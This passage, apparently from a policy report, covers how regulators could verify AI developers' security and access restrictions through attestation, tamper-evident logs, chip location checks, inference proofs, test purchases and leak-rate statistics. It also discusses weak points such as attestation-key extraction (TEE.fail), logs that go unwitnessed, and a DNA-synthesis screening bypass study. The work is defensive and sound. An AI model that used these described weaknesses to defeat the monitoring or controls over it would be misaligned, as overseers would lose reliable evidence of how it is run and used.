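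The developer also has to calibrate the monitor while the server is known to be uncompromised. If an attacker already controlled the server during calibration, the monitor would treat the attacker's changes as normal. The developer may have to recalibrate whenever it changes the model, the hardware or the software, or when customers start asking different kinds of questions. A large service might have to do this often, and it would need a server it could trust each time.

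### What a regulator could be shown

A regulator can't safely collect a full description of a company's defences, because the description would help any thief who got hold of it and the regulator's own files could become a target. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading sensitive documents at the developer's premises and taking away only their conclusions.

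| Evidence | What an inspector could see | What to keep out of the written findings |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Who tested, with what budget and access, how far they got, and whether the company fixed the flaws | The route they took |
| Access records | How many people can reach or copy the weights, and a sample of sessions with their approvals | Names and account details |
| Configuration review | How many copies exist, who runs the machines, and how fast data can leave | Locations, network maps and software versions |
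| Exfiltration test | Whether a dummy file got out, and how quickly an alarm sounded | Alarm settings |
| Confidential briefing | Suspected breaches and flaws still open | Nearly all of it |

How much a penetration test shows depends on its terms. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires an elite, well-funded outside team that has the system's design and code and an employee's login. The team tests each independent layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails. A company that gave its testers two weeks and no inside access would probably get a better-looking result. Even a demanding test provides little evidence about the strongest attackers. If ten experts fail to get in within a month, that supports a claim to SL3, but it doesn't show that 1,000 people with a billion dollars would also fail.

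Access records are easier to check. An inspector could compare the number of people able to copy the weights with RAND's SL3 benchmark of 20, then pick 50 logged sessions at random and ask who approved each one. This would reveal forgotten permissions and careless record-keeping, but not a bribed employee whose access was properly approved.

The limit on outgoing data may be the easiest claim to verify, because an inspector can measure it without trusting anyone's records. Sending 100 megabytes over a link limited to 1 megabit per second should take at least 13 minutes. The inspector would also have to look for links that the company didn't mention and repeat the measurement wherever a cloud platform holds a copy of the weights.

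Exfiltration tests come closest to outcome evidence. Thiergart and colleagues include them in their draft, and RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for both automated and manual attempts. Testers could plant a worthless file the size of the real weights and try to get it out, or alter some answers as an attacker would and count how many it takes to trigger the replay system's alarm. Such tests cover only methods the testers know, but they measure whether the defences work together.

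A company's statement that it knows of no theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. According to RAND, most advanced operations go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many never become public. In a confidential briefing, the company can at least tell a regulator how hard it has looked and what it found but couldn't explain.

A developer could publish a summary of much of this without helping a thief. The summary could give the model, the date of the last test, the class of attacker the testers imitated, and whether the test included copies held by cloud platforms. Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement in 2025 named the model and the standard. The most useful addition would be an outside tester's finding on whether the protections worked, both for Anthropic's own copies and for those at Amazon and Google.

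## Hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs

Amazon runs Claude for Bedrock on its own machines, so Anthropic largely has to trust Amazon's account of what those machines do. Attestation could replace some of that trust with evidence. An attestation is a report of the software a machine has loaded, signed by a chip in that machine. A developer can require one before giving the machine the key to decrypt a model's weights.

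### From a measurement to a key

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a machine that the machine's operator can't inspect. The hardware encrypts this area's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Nvidia's recent chips extend the protection to the GPU, where the model runs. The steps below, for a developer whose model runs on a cloud platform, are adapted from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) and, for Nvidia's chips, *EnclaveX* (2026).

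1. The developer gives the platform an encrypted copy of the weights, which is useless without the key.
2. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a digest of the software it loads. A digest is a short number that changes completely if even one character of the input changes. This one is the measurement.
3. The protected area creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which never leaves the protected area, can unlock it.
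4. The developer sends a random number, so that the machine can't answer with an old report. The hardware signs a report containing this number, the measurement and the public key.
5. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, using certificates that lead back to the manufacturer, and that the measurement matches software it has approved.
6. Only then does the developer lock the key to the weights with the machine's public key and send it. The machine unlocks it, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

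An AI server produces one report for its main processor and another for its GPU, and the developer has to check both. If the platform changed the software to copy the weights out, the measurement would change and the developer would withhold the key.

The measurement covers the software but not necessarily the weights. In the similarly named *Attestable Audit* (2026), the approved software computes a digest of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the report. The verifier can trust this digest because it has already checked the software that computed it. But approved software may still contain a bug that leaks data, and the report would not reveal it.

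### What attestation shows about a restriction

Releasing the key this way gives the developer a list of every machine that can decrypt the weights. The list is good evidence that a rule about who may hold the weights is being followed, although it doesn't cover a copy stolen before encryption.

Attestation can also help verify a rule about who may use a model, if the approved software enforces that rule. For example, if the software for Mythos 5 rejects any request without a token from an approved customer, a matching measurement shows that the machine was running this check alongside the model. Anthropic wouldn't have to rely on the platform's assurance that it was.

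Hardware attestation doesn't show who sent a request. If an outsider borrows an approved customer's login, the machine's report is the same as it would be for the customer's own staff.

### Costs and deployment

The protection slows modern GPUs only slightly, especially under heavy load. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without it. Speed fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second (15 per cent) with one request at a time, and from 971 to 943 (3 per cent) with 64 at once, which is closer to what a busy provider would experience. With 64 requests, the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, which few users would notice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7 per cent for a model of similar size and almost none for one with 70 billion weights.

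Schnabl and colleagues built a more ambitious system on much slower hardware. It lets an auditor run a safety test on a developer's model without either party seeing the other's material. The test runs on a protected machine, which signs the score together with digests of the model and the test. Customers can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. A regulator could use the same method to confirm that a cloud platform was serving the version it had examined.

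Their prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the GPU with the same kind of CPU running outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price, and measurements by Cai and colleagues suggest it could cost even less.

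By 2026 Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sold protected machines, mainly to customers who wanted to keep their data from the cloud company. A developer could also use them to protect its weights. However, neither Anthropic nor the platforms appear to have published attestation evidence for Claude. Hardware may be one obstacle. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, both of which Anthropic uses for Claude. Large models also need several chips working together. Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that protected GPUs couldn't yet do this, but Nvidia's Blackwell generation can encrypt the links between GPUs.

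### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation moves the developer's trust from the company that runs the machine to the company that made the chip. Sometimes these are the same company. Amazon designs the Nitro hardware, so a Nitro report on a Bedrock machine would still require the developer to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which report to believe. They acknowledge that a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the weights.

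Researchers have also broken the protection itself, especially with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite memory aliasing, in which an attacker makes two addresses refer to the same piece of memory to get around the barrier between them. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to recover attestation keys from an Intel server. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report for an unprotected machine. The data centre's operator, whose honesty the developer wants to check, has all the physical access these attacks need.

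Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware. Because the measurement covers firmware, a developer can then refuse keys to machines that haven't installed the fix. Other weaknesses come from the design. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's protected GPUs keep the weights unencrypted in memory, guarded only by access controls, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much.

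### Logs that reveal later changes

An attestation report describes a machine at one moment, whereas a regulator usually wants to know what happened over months. Ordinary logs are weak evidence of this because the company that keeps them can edit them. In a tamper-evident log, each new digest covers both the new entry and the digest before it:

digest of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, digest of entry *n* − 1)

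In a hash-chained log, each digest is computed from the new entry and the previous digest, so the latest digest depends on every entry so far. If a company deletes entry 6, every digest from that point on changes. The company could recompute them all and present a consistent false log. To make this detectable, it has to regularly send the latest digest to a third party it doesn't control. The third party learns nothing about the entries but can later show what the digest was. The company can still edit entries unnoticed if it added them after sending the last digest, which gives it up to a day if it sends digests nightly and up to a minute if it sends them every minute.

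*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes software that signs a receipt for each policy decision an AI system makes. The software has no public witness for its digests, so the paper presents it as a local evidence mechanism. An outside regulator would need such a witness.

A simple chain is awkward to sample, because checking one entry means recomputing all the later digests. A Merkle tree solves this by combining digests in pairs. Suppose a platform records eight requests for Mythos 5. It computes a digest for each entry, D1 to D8, and combines them into four digests (D12, D34, D56 and D78), then two (D1234 and D5678), then one, R. That evening it gives R and the number of entries to a third party.

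Three weeks later a regulator picks entry 6 at random. The platform hands over the entry and the digests D5, D78 and D1234. The regulator then uses these to compute the digests higher up the tree.

| The regulator takes | and computes |
|---|---|
| The text of entry 6 | D6 |
| D5 and D6 | D56 |
| D56 and D78 | D5678 |
| D1234 and D5678 | R |

If the result equals the lodged R, entry 6 is exactly what the platform recorded that day. If someone has since changed the customer's name in the entry, D6 will be different, and so will everything below it in the table. If someone has deleted the entry, the platform can't provide anything that produces R.

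For a million entries, the regulator would need only 20 digests to check each sampled entry, or 640 bytes at the usual digest size. If the platform had altered 1 per cent of the entries, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered entry about 95 per cent of the time. The sample would probably miss a single altered entry, but recomputing the whole tree would reveal it. The technique is mature, and *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, the public log system for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure to protect billions of them.

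Log entries can contain a hash of each prompt instead of the prompt. A platform could then delete the prompt text after 30 days, as AWS does, and still have a log that a regulator could check years later.

A platform could keep some requests out of a tamper-evident log, or write false entries to it, and the digests would still match. Attestation can reduce this risk if the approved software both runs the model and writes the log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this combination for a funding agency. The protected machine signs a record of each evaluation, and an outsider can check the signature, the approved software, the digests of the input and output, and the timestamp. A regulator could also send its own requests and ask to see their log entries.

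### Checking where a chip is

A signed report identifies a chip but not its location, which matters for export rules that allow a chip in Singapore but not in Shenzhen. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres and the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip that close to a server in Singapore can't be in China. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's signing key and use it on a machine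 near the server.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make exporters use some method of detecting diverted chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Signals from the chip and on-site audits are two of several options. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, which would let a data centre prepare. The criticism is fair, because someone who knew the date of an audit could borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

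The industry has given mixed accounts of whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

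The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Act is probably among them, since it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration in November.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. A chip that never leaves Singapore passes every location test even if a barred company rents it from abroad. The November rule on remote access tries to address this problem.

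### Proofs that don't depend on the hardware

A provider can use cryptography to prove which model produced an answer without requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, which works much like a digest of the weights. For each answer, it then computes a proof that the committed model produced that answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

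These proofs have become much faster but still require far more computation than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which its researchers tested on a Llama model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or roughly nine seconds for a 1,024-token request. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

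At that rate, a service that needs 1,000 GPUs to answer its customers would need about 72,000 more to prove every answer. Proving a random one in a thousand would add about 7 per cent. The provider would have to record each answer before learning which ones it had to prove.

The proofs also cover less than they might seem to. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that FlashProve checks one token per proof by default and doesn't check the random choices a model makes as it writes. Solberg's own system proves whole replies from a model with 32 billion weights, at 41 to 50 times the normal computing time and about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model. Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, but companies normally serve a version that rounds decimals. In Solberg's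 tests, the two versions had the same most likely next token only 86 per cent of the time.

Song's design avoids that mismatch by checking random parts of the normal calculation and allowing for rounding. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work on every answer and still pass. Stricter settings are possible, but the proof then takes more computing resources.

| | Attestation | Cryptographic proof |
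|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | About 3 per cent on a busy GPU | Roughly 40 to 95 times the normal amount |
| What it shows | Which software a particular machine loaded | That the committed model produced an answer |
| Whom to trust | The chip maker | Nobody in particular, if the mathematics and the verifier are sound |
| Who sent the request | Not shown | Not shown |

Attestation is more useful than cryptographic proofs for enforcing access restrictions, and it also takes less computation. A developer can use attestation to decide which machines receive the weights. A cryptographic proof can't do this because, as Song notes, it shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation but not which GPU performed it. A thief running a stolen copy of Mythos 5 could therefore produce a valid proof that the answers came from Mythos 5.

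## Estimating how much gets through

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can show which software or model produced an answer, but not how many barred people received one. The developer can't count those people directly, because its records list anyone who gets around the restrictions as an ordinary customer. But it can estimate their number and publish the estimate in a form that others can check.

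### Choosing what to measure

A leak rate depends heavily on its denominator. In an invented example, 200 barred firms make 2,000 attempts to open an account over three months. Sixty attempts succeed, and 50 firms end up with at least one account. Those firms send 8 million requests, and the developer's filters block 2 million of them.

| Leak rate per | Calculation | Result | Most useful for judging |
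|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 60 of 2,000 | 3 per cent | The sign-up check |
| Barred firm | 50 of 200 | 25 per cent | A rule about which companies may have the model |
| Request | 6 million of 8 million | 75 per cent | How much a company distilling the model could collect |

The developer could also say that barred firms received only 6 million of the 10 billion answers it gave that quarter, or 0.06 per cent. That figure would be accurate but of little use, because it would fall if the developer gained more honest customers, even if every barred firm kept its access.

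Another measure is the time from a breach to its detection, but a developer can only average this over the breaches it has found. Suppose it finds six breaches after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11 days, an average of 5 days, while four others are still undetected after 90 days. The average for all ten is at least 39 days. How quickly the developer needs to act depends on what the barred user wants. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek collected over 12 million exchanges in 14 days, so a two-week delay can be long enough to lose a great deal of training data.

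The number of breaches open at any moment is roughly the number that start each week multiplied by the average number of weeks they last. If two barred firms get in every week and each stays for six weeks, about 12 have access at any time. Cutting the average stay to one week would reduce that to two, even if the sign-up check did not improve.

A developer should also measure how many banned customers return. If it bans 100 customers and links 30 of them to new accounts within three months, the return rate is at least 30 per cent. The true rate may be much higher, because a customer who comes back unrecognised looks like a new one. The developer should count customers, not accounts, or one operator who uses up 500 accounts will dominate the result.

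Finally, who found each breach first is evidence of how well the developer's monitoring works. Journalists appear to have told Anthropic about the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, and Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. If outsiders find most of the known breaches, the developer's monitoring is probably weak. A low share doesn't show that it is strong, because outsiders may not have been looking. The share of outsiders' discoveries that the developer had already made is more informative. If outsiders find 20 breaches and the developer already knew about five of them, the developer detects roughly 25 per cent of the breaches that outsiders can find. This gives a rough value for *d*, the detection probability that determines how much weight a report of no violations deserves.

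### Test purchases

The most direct way to estimate a leak rate is to have authorised testers pose as barred customers and try to get accounts, much as local officials send teenagers into shops to try to buy alcohol. Every account the testers obtain is a confirmed leak, because they know they are barred.

The organiser first decides which restriction to test and through which routes, such as the developer's website, each cloud platform and a sample of integrators. The testers need permission from the developer or a regulator, since they will give false information. The staff who run the checks shouldn't know about the test, or they may check more carefully than usual. Testers who get access can ask harmless questions, because the aim is to learn whether they get an answer and how long they keep their access.

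Recording each stage separately shows which control worked. Suppose 300 testers apply, 30 get accounts, and the developer closes 18 of those within a month. The leak rate is 10 per cent at sign-up but 4 per cent after a month. A developer that published only the second figure would hide that 30 barred customers had time to use the model.

DNA synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, have a similar problem with customers who might misuse their products. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan by EBRC, an engineering-biology research consortium, to send these companies test orders from invented customers through their normal ordering systems. This tests the software and the staff together. Testing only an AI developer's classifier would miss cases where it raises a flag and nobody acts on it.

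### When none of the testers gets in

Zero successes in a test don't prove a leak rate of zero. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

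*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statisticians' rule of three, if every attempt to get past a restriction fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the leak rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. The approximation is good for more than about 30 attempts.

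A 1 per cent leak rate may still be far too high. At that rate, an evader who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A single success against a restriction on Mythos 5 could be serious, particularly if a whole team then uses the account. The testers would need about 5,840 attempts without a success to show, with the same confidence, that an evader with 100 attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting in.

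The true rate could be far below 1 per cent, and real attempts are rarely independent. If a developer refuses a company because its owner is on a list, the company gains nothing by sending the same application 99 more times. But an evader who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

Combining results from several routes can also hide a weak one. Suppose the organiser divides the 300 attempts equally among six routes, five of which never leak while the sixth leaks 5 per cent of the time. All 50 attempts on the sixth route would fail about 8 per cent of the time, and the organiser would then find no leaks on any route. An evader who found the sixth route and made 20 independent attempts would get in about 64 per cent of the time. From 50 failed attempts on a route, the organiser could conclude only that its leak rate is probably below 6 per cent.

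If some testers get in, the results give a range for the success rate. Six successes in 300 attempts give an estimate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. A regulator that wanted to know whether a developer had cut that rate from 2 to 1 per cent would therefore need far more than 300 attempts.

### Estimating the accounts that nobody caught

Test purchases measure how easily testers get in, but not how many real evaders have already done so. Ecologists face a similar problem when counting the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of accounts.

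Suppose one method, based on payment records, flags 400 accounts that break a restriction. Another, based on the timing of requests, flags 300, and 120 accounts appear on both lists. The second method therefore found 120 of the first method's 400, or 30 per cent. If it also finds 30 per cent of all violating accounts, its 300 flags imply a total of 1,000:

estimated total = (400 × 300) / 120 = 1,000

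The two methods together found 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different accounts, so they missed an estimated 420. A developer could do this calculation from records it already has, but it would have to confirm the flags first, because mistakes distort the result. If 80 of the first method's 400 accounts were honest and none of them were on the second list, the estimated total would fall from 1,000 to 800.

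The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an account neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is often untrue, because some evaders are more careful than others. For example, 1,000 violating accounts might be half careless and half careful, with each method independently catching 60 per cent of the careless accounts and 10 per cent of the careful ones.

| | Careless (500) | Careful (500) | All |
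|---|---|---|---|
| First method finds | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Second method finds | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Both find | 180 | 5 | 185 |

The formula gives 350 × 350 / 185, or about 662 accounts. The methods found 515 different accounts, so the developer would conclude that it had missed about 147, when it had really missed 485. The overlap is large because both methods find the same careless people. Accounts that neither method could detect wouldn't affect the estimate, however many there were.

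The estimate will instead be much too high if the developer closes every account on the first list before the second method runs, because few accounts will then appear on both lists. The same happens if one method looks for companies with hidden owners and the other looks for individuals in barred countries.

Comparing two lists gives a better estimate of what both missed when the lists come from unrelated sources. Anthropic and three US agencies both published lists of Chinese labs that had distilled Claude, but the agencies may have got some of the names from Anthropic, so comparing the lists would reveal little about how many labs both had missed.

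Test purchases can help check the estimate. Suppose testers open 50 accounts that break the rules, and the developer's two methods together find 20 of them, or 40 per cent. If the methods also find 40 per cent of the real violating accounts, the 580 they found would be part of a total of 1,450 instead of 1,000. The gap would suggest that both methods miss the same kinds of account, or that the testers were harder to catch than most real evaders.

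### The 1918 influenza orders

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have run a test like this on the DNA synthesis industry. For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, from 38 providers. They also ordered fragments of the gene for ricin, a poison, from some of them. The orders were legal because US law controls the complete sequences but not the fragments. The team disguised the fragments, but not so well that a provider following US screening guidance should have missed them.

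The buyer was also supposed to look suspicious. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the buyer gave a false name, had no connection to influenza research, and invented a job at an organisation that does no laboratory work. The FBI had approved the test.

Thirty-six of the 38 providers shipped fragments. Only one of them asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and it asked because it had detected the ricin. It sent the influenza fragments without comment. Together the providers sent enough to make the virus several times over. The team assembled harmless equivalents to check that the fragments would have worked.

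The 36 providers that shipped make up 95 per cent of those tested. Allowing for the small sample, the plausible range for the true rate is about 82 to 99 per cent, so chance can't explain the result. The sample left out Chinese providers, which by one estimate have 40 per cent of the world market.

The number of shipments alone doesn't show what went wrong, because a provider may have missed the fragments or recognised them and shipped anyway. Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen orders voluntarily, later told the team that they had detected the sequences. They shipped because the fragments were legal and individually harmless, and some said they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they asked for authorisation. Better software would not have stopped those shipments. An AI developer's test should likewise record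 whether the tester got in and whether anyone noticed the tester.

The providers also could not see when a customer had split an order among several companies. The labs that spread requests over several AI developers exploit the same weakness. A test that measures each company separately can therefore miss how much a barred customer can get from all of them together.

The most worrying result came from a second round of orders. Several weeks after law-enforcement officials had indicated they would have spoken to the providers, the team ordered again from eight American firms outside the consortium, this time without disguising the fragments. All eight shipped, and none asked for authorisation or checked the buyer's identity. With only eight firms, the result is compatible with up to about 31 per cent of similar firms refusing, but it is strong evidence that a warning alone hadn't fixed the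 problem.

These companies weren't breaking any rule, so 95 per cent is a poor guide to how often AI developers' restrictions fail. Anthropic, by contrast, has banned majority Chinese-owned customers and has commercial and political reasons to enforce the ban. The study is more useful as evidence that such a test is feasible. A small team got official permission, placed orders with a whole industry, told the companies privately and waited over 90 days before publishing.

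The US government has since decided to run its own tests. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that under a policy of 5 November 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test suppliers and their screening tools instead of relying on suppliers' claims about themselves. A bill in Congress would require such tests at random intervals so that companies couldn't prepare for them.

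### End-use checks on exported goods

Export officials have long visited foreign buyers to check whether they keep their promises. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes some of these visits, known as end-use checks, before it grants a licence, to confirm that the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. It makes others after delivery, to check whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

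An official who visits a data centre and finds its 1,000 chips in their racks, with the right serial numbers, knows that nobody had resold them by that day. The visit doesn't show who is using the chips remotely, or whether they will still be there next month.

Officials mostly visit buyers they already suspect, so the results of these checks don't directly give a leak rate. If officials find problems at 20 per cent of the sites they visit, the share among all buyers is probably lower. To estimate that share, they would also have to visit some buyers chosen at random.

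Officials also can't complete every check, since they need the host government's cooperation. Suppose they choose 100 buyers at random, complete 80 visits and find that four buyers have diverted their goods. The diversion rate is 5 per cent among the buyers visited, but for the whole sample it could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if none of the other 20 diverted their goods, to 24 per cent, if all of them did. Buyers who have diverted goods have more reason to avoid a visit, so officials shouldn't assume that the 20 they didn't visit resemble the rest.

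In October 2022 the bureau gave foreign governments a reason to cooperate by announcing a new policy. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the bureau could put the company concerned on a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. An AI developer could treat integrators similarly. It could ask a random sample of them for records of their users, report those that didn't reply as unverified, and eventually suspend them, but it should still include them in its estimate.

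### Evaders, testers and changing systems

Real evaders choose the easiest route they can find and switch when it closes, whereas a test measures only the routes its organisers thought of. Edison and colleagues deliberately disguised their orders less well than they could have, so their result probably understates what a determined buyer could obtain. Testers of AI restrictions would also have to hold back, because they can't bribe an employee, pay with stolen cards or spend two years building a genuine-looking company, though a state could do all three.

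Some testers may instead be too skilled to give a realistic estimate. A security specialist who knows how the developer's checks work may get in far more often than an ordinary engineer in a barred country. The organisers should say how much time, money and inside knowledge the testers had, as they would for a penetration test. Using several kinds of tester and reporting each group's results separately would also help.

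Results go out of date quickly. The team's original report, quoted by UNMC (the University of Nebraska Medical Center), covered screening practices in October 2023, more than two years before the journal article appeared. AI developers change their systems much faster. If testers make 25 attempts a month without success, they need a year to reach the 1 per cent bound. If the developer replaces its sign-up check after six months, only the last 150 attempts test the new check, so the bound on its leak rate is 2 per cent.

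Publishing detailed results could show evaders where to go. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose two goals for DNA screening by 2030 that take this into account. They want 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and they want published information to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through. The uncertainty matters because even at 90 per cent, a buyer who tried ten providers at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of reaching at least one that failed. An AI developer could similarly publish its overall leak rate and give the results for each route only to a regulator.

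### What developers publish instead

No AI developer appears to have published an estimate of how many barred users get through, whether from test purchases or from capture–recapture. Developers do publish counts of what they catch. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many accounts were banned for breaking the rules on regions or ownership.

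An eightfold rise in bans could mean that Anthropic got better at detecting violations, that more people broke the rules, or that the same people opened more accounts. Suppose 1,000 barred users each always have one working account and replace it as soon as the developer closes it. If the developer closes accounts after 30 days, it bans about 1,000 a month. If it closes them after 10 days, it bans about 3,000 a month, but all 1,000 users still have access at any time. Faster closures may make evasion harder, but the number of bans doesn't show whether anyone has given up.

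The appeal figures are also hard to interpret. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11 per cent of the appeals but less than 0.4 per cent of the bans. Neither percentage is a reliable error rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and users who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal.

Anthropic claims a cut of 90 to 99 per cent in distillers' harvests. This figure comes closer to a leak estimate, but it measures only a change and covers only the harvesting that Anthropic knows about.

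According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its share sale that its compliance measures have not always been effective and that third parties have got around its controls. Securities law gives a company a strong reason to disclose such a risk to investors, but a general warning like this one is enough.

Developers have little reason to go further voluntarily. A company that announced a 4 per cent leak rate would attract headlines and perhaps an investigation, while a competitor that had never run a test could still say it knew of no breaches. If a regulator punished every leak found in testing, developers would also be tempted to choose easy tests or inexperienced testers. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring all large developers to take the same tests, designed by someone other than the developers, and by penalising failure to fix a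 leak more heavily than the leak itself.

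## Legal duties and independent audits

None of the main AI safety laws requires developers to test how many barred users still gain access. Large developers must publish safety policies, follow them and avoid false statements about them. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year. The wording of each law determines how much these duties reveal about an access restriction.

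A published policy is design evidence, and records showing that the developer followed it are operating evidence. Proving that the policy worked requires outcome evidence. If a developer promises to give advanced help with virology only to verified scientists, for example, testers could apply with false credentials to see whether they are given access.

### What three US states require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly committee analysis called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

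An access restriction belongs in the framework only if it reduces a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

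A rule that keeps dangerous virology from unverified users fits this definition. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies mostly doesn't, because it covers companies that only want help with ordinary code. The limits on Mythos 5 are harder to classify. They are largely meant to keep a powerful hacking tool away from human attackers, but an attack that a human directs has human oversight, so it may fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it does.

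The framework must also describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights", a phrase that SB 53 doesn't define. It most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, which would include Fable 5's, but a developer could argue that it covers only models not yet on sale. For each new model, the developer must publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". These clearly include a ban on cyberattacks, but a developer might not have to list a ban on users with certain owners, because it restricts who can use the model rather than what they use it for.

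The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of this. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, which already supervises how banks check their customers. Large developers must tell this office who owns them, and privately held ones must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. The Act doesn't require developers to find out who owns their own customers.

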